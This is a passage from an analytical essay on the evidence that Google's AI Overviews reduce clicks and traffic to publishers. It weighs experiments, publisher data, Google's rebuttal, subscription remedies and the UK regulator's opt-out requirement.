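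Koebler called this comparison "neither here nor there" because 404 Media tries to block ChatGPT from copying its pages. The Google figure is more useful. It works out at about 130,000 visitors a month for a site whose founders chose not to rely on Google. A site that did rely on it would have much more to lose.

Koebler mostly implies the last step. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said more directly in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) that creators who can't get paid will "stop creating content". Prince has a commercial interest, since Cloudflare is promoting a system that charges AI companies for access to websites.

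The first step is true of sites that depend on advertising, but less true of others. The travel blog The Planet D shut down after losing 90% of its traffic, Michigan Public reported, while specialised publications with steady subscribers were better protected. But most subscribers have to find a publication before they can pay for it.

### Do AI Overviews reduce clicks?

The best-known evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 unique Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after visiting a page with a summary (26%)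 than after visiting one without (16%).

This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows them for particular kinds of search. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and somebody who asks when the next full moon is may not want to read a website anyway. Pew checked which searches produced summaries by running them again in April, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March. Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

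Pew's researchers later addressed part of this problem in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), adjusting for the length and form of each query and for how often each person tended to click. The gap remained, and for short keyword searches the odds of a click were about half as high when a summary appeared. The researchers made no causal claim, since people who see a summary may still differ in ways the adjustment missed.

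An experiment avoids this difficulty. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Over 95% of the participants in this group and the control group either noticed no change in their searches or weren't sure.

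In the June 2026 revision, which PPC Land described, AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links by 39.8%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. The share of searches that ended without a visit to any outside website rose from 54% to 73%. Clicks on advertisements did not change. People who saw AI Overviews were no more satisfied with Google than those who didn't, although Google has justified the feature by saying users like it.

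These results apply to searches that trigger an AI Overview, about 41% of those in the experiment. A loss of 0.25 clicks on 41% of searches averages about 0.10 clicks across all searches. People in the control group made 0.53 external clicks per search, so without AI Overviews they would have made about 0.63. On this rough calculation, AI Overviews reduced total visits from Google by about a sixth, which is a large loss but much smaller than the 39.8% usually quoted in headlines.

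The effect may differ from site to site. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, before and after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. An estimate of about 15% from the same researchers also circulates, but the October 2026 version of their paper gives the lower figure. The 5% figure probably understates the effect on people who saw AI Overviews, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

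### How much traffic have websites lost?

Publishers report much larger falls. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that visits from Google's unpaid results to more than 2,500 sites fell by 38% in the United States in 2025, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing* (2026). Search Engine Journal reported that Chartbeat data published by Axios in March 2026 showed search referrals falling over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next that found a smaller median fall of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025.

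The Chartbeat figures support Koebler's concern for small sites, but they measure losses from all causes combined. Digiday reported that 63% of top American news publishers lost visibility in search results after Google changed its ranking system in December 2025. That change came too late to explain much of the fall in 2025, but it will affect comparisons for 2026. Chatbots also take searches away from Google. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) reports that Padilla and colleagues found people who adopted chatbots made roughly 20% fewer searches.

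News sites may also lose more from AI Overviews than the one-sixth estimate suggests, because they depend heavily on people looking for information. Agarwal and Sen measured a clear loss for informational searches, but not for searches by people trying to buy something or reach a particular site. Even so, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 38% to AI Overviews.

Some widely cited figures start too early to be good evidence about AI Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google launched AI Overviews two years into that period. The same article cites an analysis of Similarweb data by the research firm SparkToro, which found that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website. According to The Ringer, the share was already 45% a decade earlier,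 so Google was keeping many users on its own pages long before it used AI to do so.

Publishers' traffic losses were hard to see at first. Three media executives told Digiday that they had noticed no change after AI Overviews launched, and Google's referrals to publishers rose overall in 2024. Koebler made his forecast in May 2024, before there was evidence to support it. That evidence emerged as Google showed the summaries more often.

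The loss is now severe for some site owners. The Ringer reported in August 2026 that Nicolas Bouliane, who runs the guide site All About Berlin, had told NPR that his traffic had fallen by 75% since AI Overviews launched. He said the site would not survive into 2027 at that pace. Bouliane can see how far his traffic has fallen, but he can't easily tell how much of the loss came from AI Overviews and how much from other changes to Google's ranking.

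### Google's reply

Google gave its fullest answer in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid wrote that total unpaid clicks from Google Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that Google still sent websites billions of clicks every day. She also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than before, meaning visits from people who did not quickly return to Google. According to Reid, people were searching more, asking longer questions and seeing more links.

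Reid acknowledged that some people would get a quick answer and not click, and that some sites were losing visits while others gained, particularly those with forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand reviews. She argued that reports of dramatic overall declines often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or changes that happened before the AI features existed.

Much of this criticism is fair. The Business Insider figure has the date problem Reid described, and All About Berlin is only one site. Reid's claim about total clicks is also compatible with the Chartbeat data, because Chartbeat measures publishers and Google counts visits to every kind of website. If people moved from news articles to Reddit threads and YouTube videos, publishers could lose a third of their traffic without much change in Google's total. That shift would not reassure Koebler, though, because it would move readers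 from many independent sites to a few large platforms.

"Relatively stable" is vague. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* pointed out that if people search more while total clicks stay the same, as Google claims, each search must now lead to fewer clicks on average. The post gives no click figures to show the size of the drop.

The claim about quality has less support. Reid argued in 2026 that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes one fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. If so, the extra visits people made when the experiment hid AI Overviews should have been unusually short. But Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in how long people stayed, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they went back to Google. Helen Havlak, publisher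 of the technology site The Verge, also told NPR that her site's data did not show better clicks.

The experiment can't settle whether AI Overviews have increased the total number of searches. Hiding them did not change how often people searched, but two weeks may be too short to change a habit formed over years. Google could settle the question by publishing its total clicks over time, its click rates with and without AI Overviews, and a breakdown by type and size of website. It has given publishers data on how often their pages appear in AI features, but by November 2026 it had not told them how many clicks those appearances produced.

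### Are people producing less?

The last step in Koebler's argument has much weaker support. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say only that a feedback loop is possible, in which lost traffic weakens the incentive to write and leaves AI search with less to draw on. Their study measured visits to Wikipedia, not whether its volunteers wrote less.

A more direct test, using Reddit, partly contradicts Koebler. Google cites ordinary subreddits in AI Overviews but excludes those with adult content, although both kinds appear in its standard search results. Zhang and colleagues compared daily activity in 105,012 subreddits from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, comments in ordinary subreddits rose by 12% relative to the adult ones. The increase was larger in communities where people shared opinions and experiences than in those where they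 mainly shared facts.

It seems a summary of other people's experiences can make someone want to read the discussion and join in, whereas a summary of a fact leaves little reason to visit. But AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google, largely removed the gains in the experience-based communities. The researchers also found no clear effect on new posts, which are closer to what Koebler means by original material. Reddit may be a special case because AI Overviews cite it so often.

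Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, looks more like the decline Koebler fears. Questions there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. However, a chatbot caused that drop before AI Overviews existed. Programmers may also have been asking ChatGPT the easiest questions, which Stack Overflow had often answered already.

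Some commercial publishers have cut back. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff in 2025, and that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic". In his 2025 article, Koebler was careful to write only that executives had blamed falling traffic for hundreds of layoffs. Executives may prefer to blame Google rather than their own decisions, but a publisher that loses most of its advertising income can't employ as many writers.

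A general fall in original work therefore remains an inference, though a reasonable one. Such a fall could take years to show up in AI answers, because old pages stay online after their authors stop publishing. The glue answer, for example, used an eleven-year-old comment. Subjects that need fresh reporting, such as local news or reviews of new products, would suffer first.

### Can readers pay for the open web?

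Koebler's remedy is for journalists to build direct relationships with their readers. He wrote in July 2025 that media companies should show audiences "that they are human beings" whose work is worth paying for, and he rejected both AI-written content and dependence on money from AI companies. In a later piece for Nieman Lab, he predicted that work that respects people's "time and humanity" would earn their trust and subscriptions.

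This is sensible advice for a publication like 404 Media, whose reporters find out things an AI model could not. But it depends on how many publications people will pay for. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) reported that many publishers were investing in newsletters, memberships and events, and questioned whether readers cared enough to keep journalism going.

A subscription model would work much less well for a recipe site. Someone who wants to know why cheese slides off a pizza needs the answer only once and can get it free from dozens of sites. A few cooks with devoted followings could sell newsletters or books, but most would struggle. The recipe blog Inspired Taste called its relationship with Google a "hostage situation", according to The Ringer, and offering subscriptions would not end its dependence on Google.

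Small shops want customers, so they have no reason to charge people for reading their pages. They may be safer for now, since the experiment found no clear effect on shopping searches, though it included relatively few. Forums need strangers to arrive with questions and stay to answer other people's. A fee would turn many newcomers away, and even a free login makes it harder to join a conversation on impulse.

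Koebler's own articles are less open because 404 Media requires readers to sign up. This gives the site a way to reach readers without Google, but makes each link less useful to someone who just wants to check a fact. If most good sites did the same, their owners might earn more, but the open web would shrink and casual readers would have even more reason to accept an AI summary.

### Letting websites opt out

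Regulators have tried to give websites more control without making them hide their pages from search. As recently as 2025, publishers complained that they couldn't keep their work out of AI Overviews without also leaving Google Search. On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews while staying in Search. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI answers and let them keep their content out of fine-tuning, a later stage of training AI models.

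The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) forbids Google from ranking a site lower in ordinary search results because it opted out. It gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to offer controls for individual pages. Google must also give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

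Google let publishers worldwide opt out of its AI search features from 31 August, but few rushed to do so. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* that a single switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and other AI features. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" because publishers did not know how many visits they would lose. Google had to give British publishers the click data by 3 December, but in November it had not confirmed whether publishers elsewhere would get it.

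A site that opts out alone may gain very little. Search Engine Land pointed out that Google can still write the summary from a competitor's page, and the summary will sit above the site's ordinary link. Agarwal and Sen made a similar objection, since their experiment found that people click less whenever a summary is present, whichever sites it cites. Links inside AI Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks, so clearer attribution probably won't replace the lost visits, though it is worth having for accuracy.

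An opt-out would be more powerful if many publishers used it at once, because Google would have less good material to summarise and more reason to pay for it. But each publisher would prefer the others to go first. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that some publishers have signed new deals with Google that prevent them from opting out. Payment could help large publishers, but Agarwal and Sen warned that smaller ones lack the bargaining power to get similar terms.

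The European Commission is considering whether the opt-out is enough. In December 2025 it opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, including whether Google should have paid for it. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the new opt-out in August 2026. In the United States, Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025. Penske alleges that Google forces publishers to supply material for AI answers without payment while reducing the traffic they used to get in return.
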